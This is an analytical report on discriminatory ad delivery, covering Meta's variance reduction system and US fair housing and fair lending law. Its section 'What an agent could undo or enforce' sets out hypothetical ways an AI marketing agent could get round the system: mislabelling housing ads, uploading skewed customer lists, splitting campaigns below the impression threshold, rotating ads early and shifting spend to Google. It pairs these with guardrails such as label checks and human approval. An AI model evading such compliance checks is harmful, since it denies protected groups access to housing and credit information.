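The budget split controlled spending better than it controlled who saw the ads. In the one-gender version of the clicks campaign, men accounted for 49.9% of the spending but 52.2% of the impressions, which implies that showing an ad to a woman cost about 10% more than showing it to a man. The researchers began with equal budgets because they had no earlier prices to work from. They advise advertisers to keep adjusting the shares as prices become clear.

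On Google, a thousand impressions cost least in the ordinary campaign, more when a campaign combined one gender with unlabelled users, and most when it was limited to one gender. Splitting the campaign by gender therefore cost substantially more than making no correction. This is consistent with the finding that the split cost less than the VRS on Meta, because that study compared the split with another correction rather than with no correction.

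Another advantage of a split, according to Corpus and Koenecke, is that the advertiser chooses the goal. Meta's VRS is designed only to match the eligible audience by sex and race. An agency that wanted to reach Spanish speakers, or to match the population of its state, would need another method, as would anyone advertising outside Meta.

### Who pays

Economists and computer scientists have also proposed building fairness into the auction. *Toward Controlling Discrimination in Online Ad Auctions* (Celis and colleagues, 2019), as described by Imana and colleagues, proposes constraints that balance an ad's exposure across groups. Suppose such a constraint required women to receive at least 45% of the apartment ad's impressions. The platform would sometimes have to show a woman the apartment ad, worth 0.20, instead of a rival ad worth 0.22. The rival would lose the slot, and either the platform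 or the manager would have to make up the 0.02 difference.

| Method | Who bears the cost | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| VRS | The advertiser, and people who no longer see the ad | Live ads on Meta |
| Budget split on Meta | The advertiser, but less than with the VRS | Live ads, using voter records |
| Budget split on Google | The advertiser, through dearer impressions | One agency's campaigns |
| Constraint on the auction | The platform, the advertiser or its rivals, depending on the pricing rule | Proposal |

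Who pays for the correction affects how many people see the ad. If a landlord has a fixed budget, a 12% increase in cost means that the ad reaches fewer residents. If Meta covered part of the increase, for example by discounting the extra impressions, delivery could become more even without reducing the ad's reach. Imana and colleagues recommend changing either the total value formula or the way Meta uses it to set prices, so that the platform shares the cost. That seems fair, since Meta's software helps produce the skew and Meta profits from the sale. Charging only the advertisers also risks driving some of them away. According to Imana and colleagues, research by Peysakhovich and colleagues suggests that fairness constraints can discourage advertisers from taking part at all.

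### What an agent could undo or enforce

*Addressing Discrimination in Social Media Ad Delivery* (Ebadolahi, 2025) explains that the VRS covers ads that advertisers themselves place in a covered category. A marketing agent could therefore avoid both the VRS and the targeting limits by creating the apartment campaign with the category "NONE". It might do this by mistake, perhaps because the brief describes a "lifestyle community" and never mentions renting. An agent that tests settings to find the cheapest clicks might also discover that the ad costs less without the label.

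Meta tries to catch such ads with human reviewers and machine learning, and may pause them until the advertiser corrects the label. An obvious apartment ad would probably not run for long, but a neighbourhood guide that links to the landlord's listings would be harder to catch.

An agent that applies the right label could still weaken the correction, most seriously by changing who is eligible. If it uploads a list of past enquirers that is 80% white, the VRS will steer delivery towards an audience about 80% white and report almost no variance. Meta planned to bar certain customer lists from US housing, job and financial campaigns starting in March 2025 but dropped the plan, according to its *Version 22.0*.

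An agent might also divide the campaign into so many versions that each has few impressions for the VRS to adjust. The settlement's targets excluded ads with fewer than 300 impressions, so 100 versions with 250 impressions each would put 25,000 impressions outside the targets. Replacing each ad after a few hours could have a similar effect, because the VRS takes about that long to start working. Nobody seems to have tested either case. An agent could also move the money to Google, where the VRS does not operate.

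The same agent could enforce the rules more reliably than a busy manager. Its developer could add ordinary code, outside the language model, that blocks any ad that mentions homes, jobs or loans but lacks the matching label. The code could also require a person's approval before the agent uploads a customer list or retires an ad, and set a minimum number of impressions for each version.

But an agent cannot correct a housing ad's delivery by itself. The gender ban rules out a budget split, and Meta also bars these campaigns from using bid multipliers, so the agent cannot bid more for women the way the VRS does. It can keep the eligible audience wide, use pictures that do not favour one group, and set fixed budget shares for the English and Spanish versions. It has more freedom with ads outside the special categories. The state agency's agent could run the budget split and update the shares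 every week as prices changed. A college could have its agent apply the housing label voluntarily, as Imana and colleagues did with their test ads, if it accepted the higher cost.

### After court oversight

It is not publicly known whether Meta has kept the VRS running since 27 June 2026, the end date that the Justice Department and Meta gave the court. Meta does not appear to have announced whether it kept the system or switched it off.

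Meta has kept the special ad categories. *Introducing Graph API v26.0 and Marketing API v26.0* (Farah and Jain, 2026) set out new requirements for housing, employment and financial campaigns on 29 July, a month after the settlement's term was due to end. Meta's log of other changes, which runs to 5 November, lists no removal of the categories. Neither page mentions the VRS, but that is weak evidence about whether it is still running, because Meta's guide to the categories did not mention it in May 2026 either, when the settlement still required the VRS.

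Meta may keep the system on because it has already paid to build it and switching it off would invite new lawsuits. But no court now appears to be checking the targets, and the weak results for job and credit ads suggest that Meta may do little when it has promised no particular result. Meta could also leave the system on and loosen its limits, and advertisers would have no way of noticing.

An outsider could check whether the VRS is still working by repeating the test with the hair product ad. Running two copies for each of three audiences, at $20 a copy, would cost $120. If the people shown the labelled copies were still about 43% Black and those shown the others were more than 60% Black, the VRS would almost certainly still be working. If both groups were more than 60% Black, the label would no longer be changing who sees the ad.

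## What fair housing law requires of advertising

The Fair Housing Act applies to every ad for a home in the United States. Congress passed it in 1968, when landlords advertised in newspapers and anyone who bought the paper could read the ads. The Act clearly covers what an ad says, but how far it covers software used to select who sees the ad is less clear. The Supreme Court has never ruled on this.

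### What the Act forbids

The main prohibitions are in section 3604 of the U.S. Code, *Discrimination in the sale or rental of housing and other prohibited practices*. Section 3605 covers home loans.

| Provision | What it forbids | Example in advertising | Does a claim need intent? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3604(a), and 3604(f) for disability | Refusing to rent or sell a home, or otherwise making it unavailable | Hiding vacancies from Black renters | No |
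| 3604(b) | Offering different terms or services | Offering a free month's rent only in ads for white renters | Not under HUD's current rules; the Supreme Court has not decided |
| 3604(c) | Publishing an ad that indicates a preference | A headline that says "no children" | No |
| 3605 | Discriminating in home loans | Keeping mortgage offers from Hispanic buyers | No |

Intent still matters under all four, because a landlord who deliberately excludes a group has a much weaker defence. The table shows only whether a claim can succeed without intent.

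Fair housing law judges an ad's wording and pictures by what they convey. In *Ragin v. New York Times* (1991), a federal appeals court asked how an ordinary reader would understand the ads, not what the advertisers had meant. The plaintiffs had complained that the newspaper's housing ads used almost exclusively white models for years. HUD's regulations, *Discriminatory Conduct Under the Fair Housing Act*, also cover photographs and symbols. An agent that put a white tenant in one picture would probably not break this rule, but it might if it did so in every picture for dozens of buildings, even if no person at the company had looked at them.

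This ban also applies to some landlords who are exempt from most of the Act. An owner who lives in a building with four or fewer households can be exempt from HUD's other rules on renting, but must still follow the ones on advertising.

The ad for the forty apartments indicates no preference, but HUD's regulations also cover where an ad runs. They prohibit choosing "media or locations for advertising" that deny part of the market information about homes because of race or another protected trait. A landlord who advertised only in a newspaper with white readers, in order to avoid Black tenants, would break that rule, and choosing an online audience for the same reason seems much the same. But HUD wrote the rule to interpret a provision about what ads indicate. Since the Supreme Court's *Loper Bright* decision in 2024, judges no longer have to defer to an agency's reading of an unclear statute,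 and a judge could find that HUD's rule goes beyond the statute.

Section 3604(d) also makes it illegal to tell people, because of their race, that a home is unavailable when it is not. This fits delivery skew poorly, because failing to show someone an ad is not a statement. HUD's regulation is broader and includes limiting information "by word or conduct" about homes a person could afford.

### Steering

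HUD's examples of how an estate agent can steer people by race or another protected trait include discouraging someone from viewing a home, failing to mention a neighbourhood's attractions, telling buyers they would not be comfortable with the neighbours, and assigning tenants to a certain floor. A person steered in these ways may still find a home, but has fewer to choose from.

Suppose the property company has two buildings, the first in a mostly white neighbourhood and the second in a mostly Black one. The agent advertises both across the whole city and moves money toward whoever responds, until white residents mainly see ads for the first building and Black residents mainly see ads for the second. The result is close to what happens when an estate agent steers people to neighbourhoods by race, but a count of housing ads per person would show no disparity because both groups see the same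 number.

HUD's regulations define steering as restricting choices "because of" race, which usually means that an estate agent looked at a client and made an assumption. An optimising agent may never have taken race into account. However, the current regulations also cover practices that are discriminatory in effect, including those that reinforce segregated housing patterns, even if neither group sees fewer homes overall. The company's campaign might fit that description, but a plaintiff would have to show that the ads changed where people lived, or predictably would. Nobody appears to have measured that for online ads.

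### The Texas tax credit case

The leading authority on claims without intent is the U.S. Supreme Court's *Texas Department of Housing and Community Affairs v. Inclusive Communities Project, Inc* (2015). A Texas state agency distributed federal tax credits to developers of low-income housing. The Inclusive Communities Project, a non-profit that helped poorer families find homes, argued that the agency kept Dallas segregated by giving too many credits to projects in Black areas and too few to projects in white suburbs. The agency had approved credits for 49.7% of the proposed units in areas that were less than 10% white, but only 37.4% in areas that were at least 90% white. (Both figures leave out housing for the elderly.)

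Texas argued that the Act, by using the words "because of race", bans only actions for which race was one of the reasons. The Court disagreed by five votes to four. Justice Anthony Kennedy's majority opinion relied on the words "otherwise make unavailable", which describe an action's result rather than its motive. Employment law also contains the words "because of", and the Court had long allowed disparate impact claims there. Kennedy added that when Congress amended the Act in 1988, all nine federal appeals courts that had considered the question already allowed such claims. Congress kept the wording and added exemptions that would have been pointless if the Act covered only intentional discrimination.

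The same opinion made these claims harder to win by requiring plaintiffs to identify a policy that caused the statistical disparity, in addition to showing that the disparity exists. The Court imposed this "robust causality" requirement partly because companies afraid of being sued over their numbers might adopt racial quotas. When the case returned to the trial court in 2016, the judge dismissed the Inclusive Communities Project's claim because the group had not identified a specific policy that caused the disparity.

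HUD's regulation, the eCFR's *Discriminatory effect prohibited*, divides a claim into stages:

1. The plaintiff must prove that a particular practice caused a discriminatory effect, or predictably will.
2. The defendant must then prove that the practice is necessary to achieve a substantial, legitimate and non-discriminatory interest. Speculation is not enough.
3. The plaintiff can still win by proving that another practice would serve that interest with less discriminatory effect.

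The outcome of a case can depend on who has to prove what. The Texas trial court ruled against the state agency because the agency could not prove that no better alternative existed. The appeals court reversed because HUD had by then published its regulation, which requires the plaintiff to prove that a better alternative exists.

Courts also differ on causation. According to the Pro Bono Desk Manual's *Discriminatory Effect*, the Fifth Circuit, the federal appeals court for Texas, Louisiana and Mississippi, applies a stricter test than most. The plaintiff must show either that a change in how the defendant enforced a policy caused the disparity, or that the policy made the minority group the dominant group among those affected. Morris-Sammons (2025), in *Pleading for Housing Justice*, criticises courts for using robust causality to analyse disparities without considering the history of segregation.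 The criticism also applies to advertising, because a judge who looks only for a direct link may attribute a disparity to Black residents' low click rate and ignore any past exclusion behind that rate.

### An agent that maximises enquiries

Suppose 300,000 adults are eligible to see the apartment ad, and 90,000 of them (30%) are Black. The manager tells the agent to get as many enquiries as possible for the money. After a month the ad has reached 3,000 people, of whom 360 (12%) are Black. It has reached 0.4% of the eligible Black adults and about 1.3% of the other eligible adults. A Black renter who didn't see the ad sues the property company.

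The renter can easily identify a policy, because the agent applied a written instruction to every budget decision. In the Texas case, by contrast, the plaintiff was challenging years of discretionary choices by officials. If the company kept the kind of log described earlier, the renter's lawyers could also find the day the agent dropped an ad or moved its budget.

Causation is harder to prove, because Meta's auction and other advertisers' bids also affect who sees the ad. Suppose an expert runs the same ad with a fixed budget and no agent, and 20% of the people it reaches are Black. Then only eight of the 18 missing percentage points came from the agent's decisions. The company could argue that Meta caused the other ten. The Supreme Court's opinion supports that argument, because a plaintiff must show that the defendant's policy caused the disparity. The renter could reply that using Meta's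 click objective was also the company's policy.

The company would also dispute the 30% baseline, because it includes people who are not looking for a home or could not pay the rent. If only 18% of likely tenants were Black, the shortfall would be six percentage points instead of 18.

The Fifth Circuit's test could defeat the claim in Texas. About 297,000 eligible people never saw the ad, and 89,640 of them (30.2%) were Black. Black residents were therefore not the dominant group among those who missed it, and would not have been even if the agent had shown the ad to no Black residents. Almost any ad on a small budget gives the same result, because nearly everyone misses it. The renter could better argue that the company had changed its policy, for instance if 20% of its audience was Black before it started using the agent.

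The weakest part of the claim is probably that missing an ad made an apartment "unavailable". The renter could have found the building through its website, a sign outside or Facebook's page of housing ads. If half the apartments are still empty when the suit begins, the company can offer one. The argument is much stronger if the company advertised only on Meta and all forty apartments went within two weeks to people who had seen the ad, because none were left by the time anyone else heard of them.

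Filling empty apartments cheaply is clearly a legitimate interest, and the Court wanted businesses to have room for ordinary decisions about profit. It reserved liability for "artificial, arbitrary, and unnecessary barriers". But the company has to defend the practice it used, and more enquiries don't necessarily lead to more tenants. If an agent doubles enquiries by attracting people who cannot afford the rent, it has not helped to fill the building. The company would need records showing that the agent's choices led to more leases or shorter vacancies.

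The renter's best evidence may be that the company had alternatives. It could have reserved part of the budget for every version of the ad, given each version a minimum number of clicks before dropping it, or used pictures without people. These changes can have little effect on bookings. In the earlier example of the English and Spanish ads, twenty rounds of shifting money brought only about 3% more bookings than an even split. If the company's own figures were similar, it would struggle to explain why it needed the more skewed method.

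All of those alternatives are race-neutral, which matters because the Court warned that orders imposing racial targets "might raise difficult constitutional questions". A judge would more readily order the company to keep testing every ad than to make 30% of its audience Black. Someone could raise the same objection to the VRS, but Meta agreed to it, so no court had to consider the objection. The VRS is also easier to defend than a quota for tenants, because it affects only who hears about a home, not who gets one.

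The renter's claim would be serious but not easy to win, and much would depend on how quickly the apartments were let. The renter might have a separate, simpler case if tests showed that the agent chose a different audience when the example tenant in its brief was called DeShawn instead of Connor. That would be evidence of disparate treatment, and HUD's regulation does not allow a business justification as a defence to it. Courts would still have to decide whose intention it was when the manager did not know what the agent had done.

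### The federal cases against Facebook and Meta

The federal government has brought at least one claim about ad delivery under the Act, against Facebook. HUD opened the case itself, charged Facebook in March 2019 and referred it to the Justice Department, which sued on 21 June 2022. The Justice Department classifies the case under three legal theories.

Trait-based targeting concerns menus like those ProPublica tested, which let advertisers choose an audience by trait. This is the most familiar theory of liability because a person makes the choice, using tools the platform supplies.

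Lookalike targeting covers Lookalike Audiences and the Special Ad Audiences that Sapiezynski and colleagues tested. An agent that uploads a list of past enquirers raises the same issue.

The theory about personalisation algorithms concerns ad delivery. It was the most novel of the three and is the closest to the problem of the forty apartments, but it does not quite match the renter's case. The department accused a platform of using race to help decide who received housing ads, while the renter is suing an advertiser whose agent may never have used race.

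A court approved the settlement six days after the department filed its complaint. Meta agreed to build the VRS and paid a civil penalty of $115,054, then the maximum under the Act.

The settlement set no precedent, because the court never decided whether the allegations were true or whether the Act covers software that chooses an ad's audience. The agreement bound only Meta and the government. A judge hearing a case against Google, a landlord or even Meta could reject all three theories. The case is good evidence of how government lawyers read the Act in 2022, but the present administration reads it very differently.

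### The federal retreat from disparate impact

In spring 2024, HUD issued guidance on digital advertising. It warned that ad delivery, as well as targeting, could violate the Act, and advised advertisers to label their housing ads and monitor who received them. In 2025 HUD revoked some guidance documents as inconsistent with the text of the Act, according to the National Apartment Association's *Federal Regulatory Changes Seek to Limit Disparate Impact Liability*. It is unclear whether the advertising guidance was among them. That guidance never bound the courts. Advertisers should not treat it as HUD's current view, because it relied partly on a theory that HUD now wants to abandon.

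On 23 April 2025, President Trump signed Executive Order 14281, which made it federal policy to eliminate disparate impact liability "in all contexts to the maximum degree possible" and required agencies to review their regulations. HUD (2026) responded on 14 January by proposing to delete its three-stage test and a sentence that lets people prove violations of its other housing rules by their effects. The ban on choosing media to keep information from a protected group would remain, but plaintiffs could no longer cite HUD's rules to argue that a violation does not require intent.

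The January proposal is not final. HUD sent the White House budget office a draft final rule in August 2025, according to Consumer Finance Monitor's *HUD Proposes to Remove Its Fair Housing Act Disparate Impact Rule* (2026), but published only a proposal five months later. On 10 August 2026, HUD described the proposal as still pending, added a plan to remove similar provisions from its rules for organisations that receive HUD money, and accepted comments on that addition until 9 October. No final rule appears to have followed by early December, so the three-stage test remains in force.

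HUD wants to repeal the test partly because it thinks courts should develop the standard themselves. It argues that judges no longer defer to its reading of the Act and that case law has changed since it wrote the test. It also adopts the executive order's argument that disparate impact liability creates a nearly insurmountable presumption of discrimination whenever groups have different outcomes. In August HUD added that organisations cannot know whether they are at risk without counting people by race, and that fear of liability then pushes them to balance their numbers, which it regards as racial discrimination.

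Opponents say repeal would cause confusion without changing the law. LDF, a civil rights legal organisation, argues that both housing providers and tenants rely on the regulations to understand their obligations, and that HUD has given no reasoned basis for removing them. The National Low Income Housing Coalition (NLIHC) objects that HUD did not explain why it would drop the language on perpetuating segregation. NLIHC also reports that HUD received more than 1,400 comments on the January proposal, which the department must consider before issuing a final rule. MALDEF (2026), a Latino civil rights organisation, called the August addition arbitrary and capricious, the legal standard for striking down a regulation.

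HUD describes its own test inaccurately. The test requires the plaintiff to prove that a practice caused the disparity, and a gap between groups creates no presumption. The concern about racial balancing is more serious. The Supreme Court shared it in 2015 but still allowed disparate-impact claims, while demanding proof of causation and preferring race-neutral remedies. In August, HUD also relied heavily on a different statute, Title VI of the Civil Rights Act of 1964, which the Court has read as covering only intentional discrimination. The Court has read the Fair Housing Act as covering unintentional discrimination too.

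The argument about clarity slightly favours the opponents. When HUD (2013) adopted the test, it said that the department and most federal courts already used it, and that a written rule would make the law more predictable. HUD then rewrote the rule in 2020, a court blocked that version before it took effect, and HUD restored the original in 2023. These changes have not given landlords much certainty. Without any rule, however, landlords would depend on how their local courts approach the question, and the example of the 297,000 people suggests that the same campaign could be defensible in Dallas and risky in Chicago.

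### Who can still sue

An executive order can direct federal agencies, but neither it nor HUD can amend an Act of Congress or overrule the Supreme Court. The January proposal states that it would not "affect any rights or obligations". If HUD finishes the repeal, a renter could still bring a disparate impact claim under the Act and rely on *Inclusive Communities*. Lehman (2026) explains in *What HUD's Disparate Impact Proposal Means for Housing Justice* that the judge would then decide the claim without HUD's test. The result might be similar in many courts, because the three stages are older than the regulation and the Supreme Court expects the plaintiff to show a less discriminatory alternative. Only Congress or a new Supreme Court decision could remove the claim.

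States can also act, and HUD acknowledges that its proposal would not override state law. The National Fair Housing Alliance (NFHA, 2026) reported that on 17 September 2026, fourteen state attorneys general said in new guidance that federal and state civil rights protections remain enforceable and that they will continue to enforce them. The guidance covers areas including housing, lending and employment. A company that advertises apartments in several states therefore cannot base its compliance on federal priorities alone.

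The practical loss is in enforcement. HUD began the case against Facebook, and it could investigate without finding a renter who knew they hadn't been shown an ad. A private plaintiff has to discover the skew, persuade a federal court that it harmed them personally and pay for experts. Private fair housing groups are better placed than individuals to do this, and they already process the vast majority of housing discrimination complaints, according to NFHA's *2026 Fair Housing Trends Report* (2026). But attempts to cut their federal funding led some to close temporarily and most to reduce their services.

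These groups and the Justice Department handled 20,805 complaints in 2025, down from 24,001 in 2024. NFHA argues that the fall does not mean less discrimination, which is reasonable because there were fewer staff to take complaints. The count also omits cases handled by HUD and by state and local agencies, because HUD refused to share the data. *Judge blocks HUD overhaul of fair housing grants* (Williams, 2026) reports that a federal judge ruled in August 2026 that HUD had failed to justify a sharp overhaul of its fair housing grants. The ruling may help the groups keep some of their funding, but auditing an ad campaign takes skills and money that few of them have needed before.

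## What fair lending law requires of advertising

An agent that advertises credit cards, car loans or business loans operates under a federal law, the Equal Credit Opportunity Act. Congress passed it in 1974 to stop lenders from discriminating by sex or marital status. In 1976 Congress added race, colour, religion, national origin, age, income from public assistance and the good-faith use of certain consumer credit rights. Mortgage lenders have to comply with both this Act and the Fair Housing Act.

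The Equal Credit Opportunity Act is hard to apply to advertising because it forbids lenders to discriminate against "any applicant", and someone who never saw a loan ad has usually not applied. Regulation B, which sets out how lenders must comply, has partly addressed this problem since 1975 by banning statements that would discourage people from applying. The Federal Reserve Board wrote the ban, and the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB) took over the regulation in 2011. The CFPB's *Equal Credit Opportunity Act (Regulation B)* (2026), a final rule that rewrote much of the regulation, gives the example of a lender whose sign offers credit only to people under 65. Without the ban, the sign would keep older people from applying, so the lender would never have to reject them.

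### Townstone and people who never apply

The leading case concerns Townstone Financial, a small mortgage lender in Chicago whose radio show was in effect a long ad for its loans. In 2020 the CFPB sued, alleging that remarks on the show had discouraged Black people from applying. On one broadcast, a speaker described the South Side of Chicago between Friday and Monday as "hoodlum weekend". The CFPB also alleged, according to the National Law Review, that Townstone's applications for homes in majority-Black neighbourhoods were out of line with those of its peers.

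A district judge dismissed the case in 2023, reasoning that the Act uses the word "applicant" 26 times and never discusses conduct before an application (Consumer Financial Services Law Monitor, *Seventh Circuit Reverses District Court Decision, Expands ECOA to Include Prospective Applicants*, 2024). The Seventh Circuit unanimously reversed that decision in *CFPB v. Townstone Financial, Inc* (2024). It relied on a part of the Act that authorises regulations to prevent evasion, since a lender could evade the ban on rejecting people for discriminatory reasons by discouraging them from applying. The result did not depend on deference to the agency, because the court applied *Loper Bright*. It was one of the first appeals courts to do so, according to Mondaq's *Applying Loper Bright, the Seventh Circuit Holds That ECOA Protects Prospective Applicants*.

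Townstone settled in November 2024 and paid $105,000. Four months later, under a new administration, the CFPB joined Townstone in asking the judge to cancel the settlement. The CFPB now says it did so because of "significant undisclosed problems" with its own handling of the case and because of the infringement of Townstone's right to free speech. The judge refused in June 2025 because cancelling the settlement would "erode public confidence in the finality of judgments", according to Bloomberg Law's *Judge Denies Trump CFPB's Bid to Vacate Chicago Redlining Deal* (2025). The *Townstone Order* notes that the appeals court had not addressed whether the First Amendment protected the remarks.

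The appeals court's decision still binds federal courts in Illinois, Indiana and Wisconsin, but it is of limited help in addressing delivery skew. Anyone who tuned in could hear Townstone's remarks, whereas people left out of an online campaign never see the ad. To treat their exclusion as discouragement, a regulator has to argue that a lender's choice of where to advertise also communicates something.

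### Redlining through marketing

Government lawyers have made that argument in redlining cases. Redlining originally meant refusing loans in certain neighbourhoods, usually because of the residents' race. Many modern cases concern lenders that receive few applications from such neighbourhoods. A regulator compares the lender's application numbers with its competitors', then checks whether the placement of its branches and advertising explains any shortfall.

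In 2016 the CFPB and the Justice Department accused BancorpSouth, a Mississippi bank, of directing nearly all its marketing in the Memphis area away from minority neighbourhoods. They also accused it of keeping its branches out of those neighbourhoods and treating Black applicants worse than white ones. The case cost the bank $10.6 million, according to Good Morning America's *Fair housing groups file lawsuit arguing federal rule* (2026).

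The legal basis for using marketing in this way was an official comment that the Federal Reserve Board added to Regulation B in 1985. The regulation banned discouraging statements, and the comment extended the ban to "acts or practices". One opponent of the 2026 rule told the CFPB that dozens of court-approved settlements over redlining had relied partly on the ban on discouragement. But these settlements, like Meta's over housing ads, set no precedent. Lenders objected that opening a branch or buying an ad is a routine business decision, and one credit union pointed out that its charter already restricted where it could operate.

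Intent was easier to argue in the BancorpSouth case than it would be in most cases involving agents, because people had planned the bank's branches and marketing. An agent could miss the same areas just by showing ads where response rates are highest.

### What the 2026 rule changed

The CFPB published its final rule on 22 April 2026, and it took effect on 21 July. The agency had received about 64,500 comments on its proposal, most of them opposed, and adopted it unchanged. The last column of the table is for a hypothetical case in which an agent shows loan ads mostly to white people without being told to.

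| Part of Regulation B | Before | Since 21 July 2026 | Consequence for the lender |
|---|---|---|---|
| Effects test | A neutral practice could break the law because of its results | Only intentional discrimination counts | A skewed audience without intent cannot support a claim under the regulation |
| Discouragement | Covered statements and, in the official comment, "acts or practices" | Covers only words and images | The choice of audience is exempt, but the creative is not |
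| Special purpose credit programmes | Companies could reserve loans for a disadvantaged group, including by race or sex | Companies may not use race, colour, national origin or sex | The lender cannot offset the skew with loans reserved for Black borrowers |

The effects test, Regulation B's name for disparate impact, resembled HUD's test for housing. It never clearly covered advertising, because the regulation mentioned the test in connection with judging creditworthiness, which happens after someone applies for credit. Removing the test therefore probably matters more for software that approves loans than for software that advertises them.

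The bigger change for advertising is to the rule against discouraging people from applying for credit. The CFPB now defines a statement as words or images, which excludes business decisions such as "where to advertise". Encouraging one group to apply cannot count as discouraging people outside the intended audience. A statement breaks the rule only if the lender knows, or should know, that it would make a reasonable person expect a refusal or worse terms because of a protected trait.

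A lender can be liable for what its agent writes. If the agent writes the headline "Loans for people under 40" and the platform shows it to a woman of 68, she could reasonably conclude that the lender would turn her down because of her age. A lender that let the agent publish the headline unread would have trouble arguing that it was not responsible for knowing what the ad said. If the agent had instead written a neutral headline and shown it only to people under 40, she would have no claim for discouragement.

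Several groups warned that this leaves out the way discrimination now happens online. The CFPB accepted that targeting technology "may present new risks for consumers" but replied that the "knows or should know" standard was enough. That standard doesn't cover delivery skew, because it applies only to statements, and the lender has made no statement to a person it never reached. The agency expects that some lenders may exclude groups from campaigns and that some people may not hear about certain loans as a result, but it also expects other laws to limit the harm.

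The CFPB is right that people can hardly be discouraged by an ad they don't know exists. But the ban on discouraging applicants was meant to make credit equally available, and someone who has never heard of a loan is no more likely to apply for it than someone who has been told not to.

Special purpose credit programmes offer loans to people who would otherwise struggle to get them. A bank could previously limit such a programme to Black borrowers if, without it, they would probably not get the loan or would get it on worse terms. Companies may still limit a programme by religion, marital status, age or income from public assistance, but they must now show that, without the programme, each borrower would not have got the loan because of that trait. Critics say no lender will comply, because it would have to declare that it would otherwise have broken the law. The CFPB replied that a lender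 seeking an exception to the Act's central ban should have to explain why it is needed. The new limits do not apply to programmes run by non-profit organisations or expressly authorised by law.

These programmes were small. Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac, the government-sponsored companies that buy mortgages from lenders, bought about 15,000 loans made through them in 2023, or 0.8% of their purchases that year. Ending the programmes has little effect on total lending, but it removes one of the few ways a lender could direct both its loans and its advertising to people it had failed to reach.

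### Does the Act itself cover unintended discrimination?

The CFPB relies mainly on the wording of the Equal Credit Opportunity Act, which bans discrimination "on the basis of" protected traits but has no phrase about results, such as the Fair Housing Act's "otherwise make unavailable", on which the Supreme Court relied. According to the CFPB, the Federal Reserve Board found the effects test only in congressional reports, which are not law. The agency also shares HUD's concern about racial balancing.

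Opponents reply that the reports are unusually clear. In 1976 a Senate committee wrote that courts could "look at the effects of a creditor's practices" and cited the employment case in which the Supreme Court first accepted disparate impact. The Act also requires courts to consider whether a violation was intentional when they set punitive damages, which suggests that some violations are unintentional. The CFPB answers that this could refer to degrees of intent, such as malice and recklessness.

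A stronger objection is that the Fair Housing Act's section on home loans also lacks any phrase about results, yet the Supreme Court treated it as covering disparate impact. The CFPB says that section is different because it sits beside an exemption for property appraisers that would be pointless if only intent mattered. That is a real difference, but the Court gave little explanation of its reading, so it is hard to know how much the exemption mattered.

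Lower courts have not settled the question either. Appeals courts in two circuits have found that the Act covers disparate impact, though the Supreme Court vacated one of those decisions on other grounds. Two more circuits have assumed that it does without deciding. None of the four analysed the Act's wording closely. The CFPB's reading could well win at the Supreme Court, but the agency had never taken this position before, according to Husch Blackwell's *CFPB Finalizes Major Regulation B Overhaul* (2026).

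Opponents also argued that the effects test matters most when software makes the decisions, because intent is then hard to prove. The CFPB replied that the test could burden developers and users of AI models that might expand access to credit. In its view, Congress had already decided the question, and the consequences could not change that decision.

### The challenge in court

Two non-profit groups, the National Fair Housing Alliance and Rise Economy, sued on 27 May 2026 to overturn the rule. Their co-plaintiffs are BLDS and SolasAI, companies that help lenders find and reduce bias in credit models, according to Consumer Finance Monitor's *Advocacy Groups and Private Companies File Lawsuit Against Revised ECOA Rule* (2026). The plaintiffs argue that the rule contradicts the Act and that the CFPB did not follow required procedures. They also argue that the rule is invalid because of how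 the agency's acting director was appointed, as Orrick's *Fair lending groups sue CFPB over Reg B final rule* (2026) reports.

The plaintiffs did not ask the court to suspend the rule while the case continues, so lenders have been operating under it since July. The last brief is due on 12 January 2027, and Consumer Finance Monitor (2026) expects the losing side to appeal. A ruling against the CFPB could restore the old regulation, but the Act would still give some protection to lenders that relied in good faith on the new one before the court struck it down.

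A person who was refused a loan can sue without waiting for this case to be decided, and the judge in that suit could disagree with the CFPB about whether the Act covers disparate impact. But the Act lets only an "aggrieved applicant" bring a private suit, which is a serious obstacle for someone who never saw the ad.

### What still binds lenders

The Act still prohibits intentional discrimination, including through a proxy. The new official comment covers neutral criteria that a lender designs or applies "with the intention of advantaging or disadvantaging individuals" because of a protected trait. A lender that uses postcodes in order to reject Black applicants breaks the law even if its software never receives anyone's race.

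It is less clear whether the Act still applies to a lender that deliberately hides its ads from Black people. Critics warned the CFPB that the new wording would protect a lender that sends offers to one group in order to exclude another. The agency replied that discrimination before an application "remains addressable", but did not explain how the Act would protect someone who never applied because the lender had left them out.

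Mortgage lenders still face disparate impact claims under the Fair Housing Act, so an agent that steers mortgage ads away from Black neighbourhoods creates a legal risk that it would not create under federal law by doing the same with credit card ads. The Community Reinvestment Act also requires banks to serve the credit needs of their communities, but it does not cover independent mortgage companies.

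State law varies more than the CFPB's frequent references to it suggest:

- New Jersey's Law Against Discrimination covers credit as well as housing. In December 2025 the state's civil rights agency adopted detailed rules on proving disparate impact under that law.
- In Massachusetts, the student lender Earnest agreed in July 2025 to pay $2.5 million to settle the attorney general's claims, which included a claim that its underwriting model put Black and Hispanic applicants at a disadvantage. The case concerned people who had applied, not people who had missed an ad.
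- California allows disparate impact claims over housing, including home loans. Its general civil rights law for businesses, the Unruh Act, usually requires proof of intent, so it would be less help to someone who missed a credit card ad.

### A card issuer that follows the conversions

Suppose a credit card company lets an agent spend $100,000 a month on direct mail and local websites in a city with 100 postcodes of 10,000 residents each. (The agent could not choose postcodes for a credit ad on Facebook.) Twenty of the postcodes are majority-Black, and 150,000 of the city's 250,000 Black residents live in them, along with 50,000 other people.

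The agent starts by spending $1,000 in each postcode. Every $1,000 brings eight completed applications in the majority-Black postcodes and ten elsewhere, so the agent moves money out of the twenty majority-Black postcodes until they receive $4,000 between them. It now spends an average of 6 cents on each Black resident and about 11 cents on everyone else. If the response rates hold, applications rise from 960 a month to 992, a gain of just over 3%.

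Under the old federal rule, a regulator could have argued that withdrawing from those postcodes was a practice that discouraged Black residents from applying. It could also have brought a claim under the effects test. The company had a legitimate interest in cheap applications, but it would have struggled to show that it needed to cut spending by 80% for a gain of 3%. The regulator's case would have been weakest on the law, because a court might have held that the effects test protects only applicants, or that not sending mail is not a statement. A lender in this position would still have had good reason to settle.

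Under the new federal rule, the company would probably win. The agent decided only where to advertise, and its mail to other postcodes encouraged people without discouraging anyone. The answer could change if the log showed that a manager had told the agent to avoid Black neighbourhoods, or that the agent had itself chosen postcodes by race. Even then, the government would have to establish that the Act protects people who never applied, which is in doubt.

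Continuing the campaign after an audit reveals the racial gap would be some evidence of intent, but probably not enough by itself, because a company can know that a policy affects one group more and still have adopted it for another reason.

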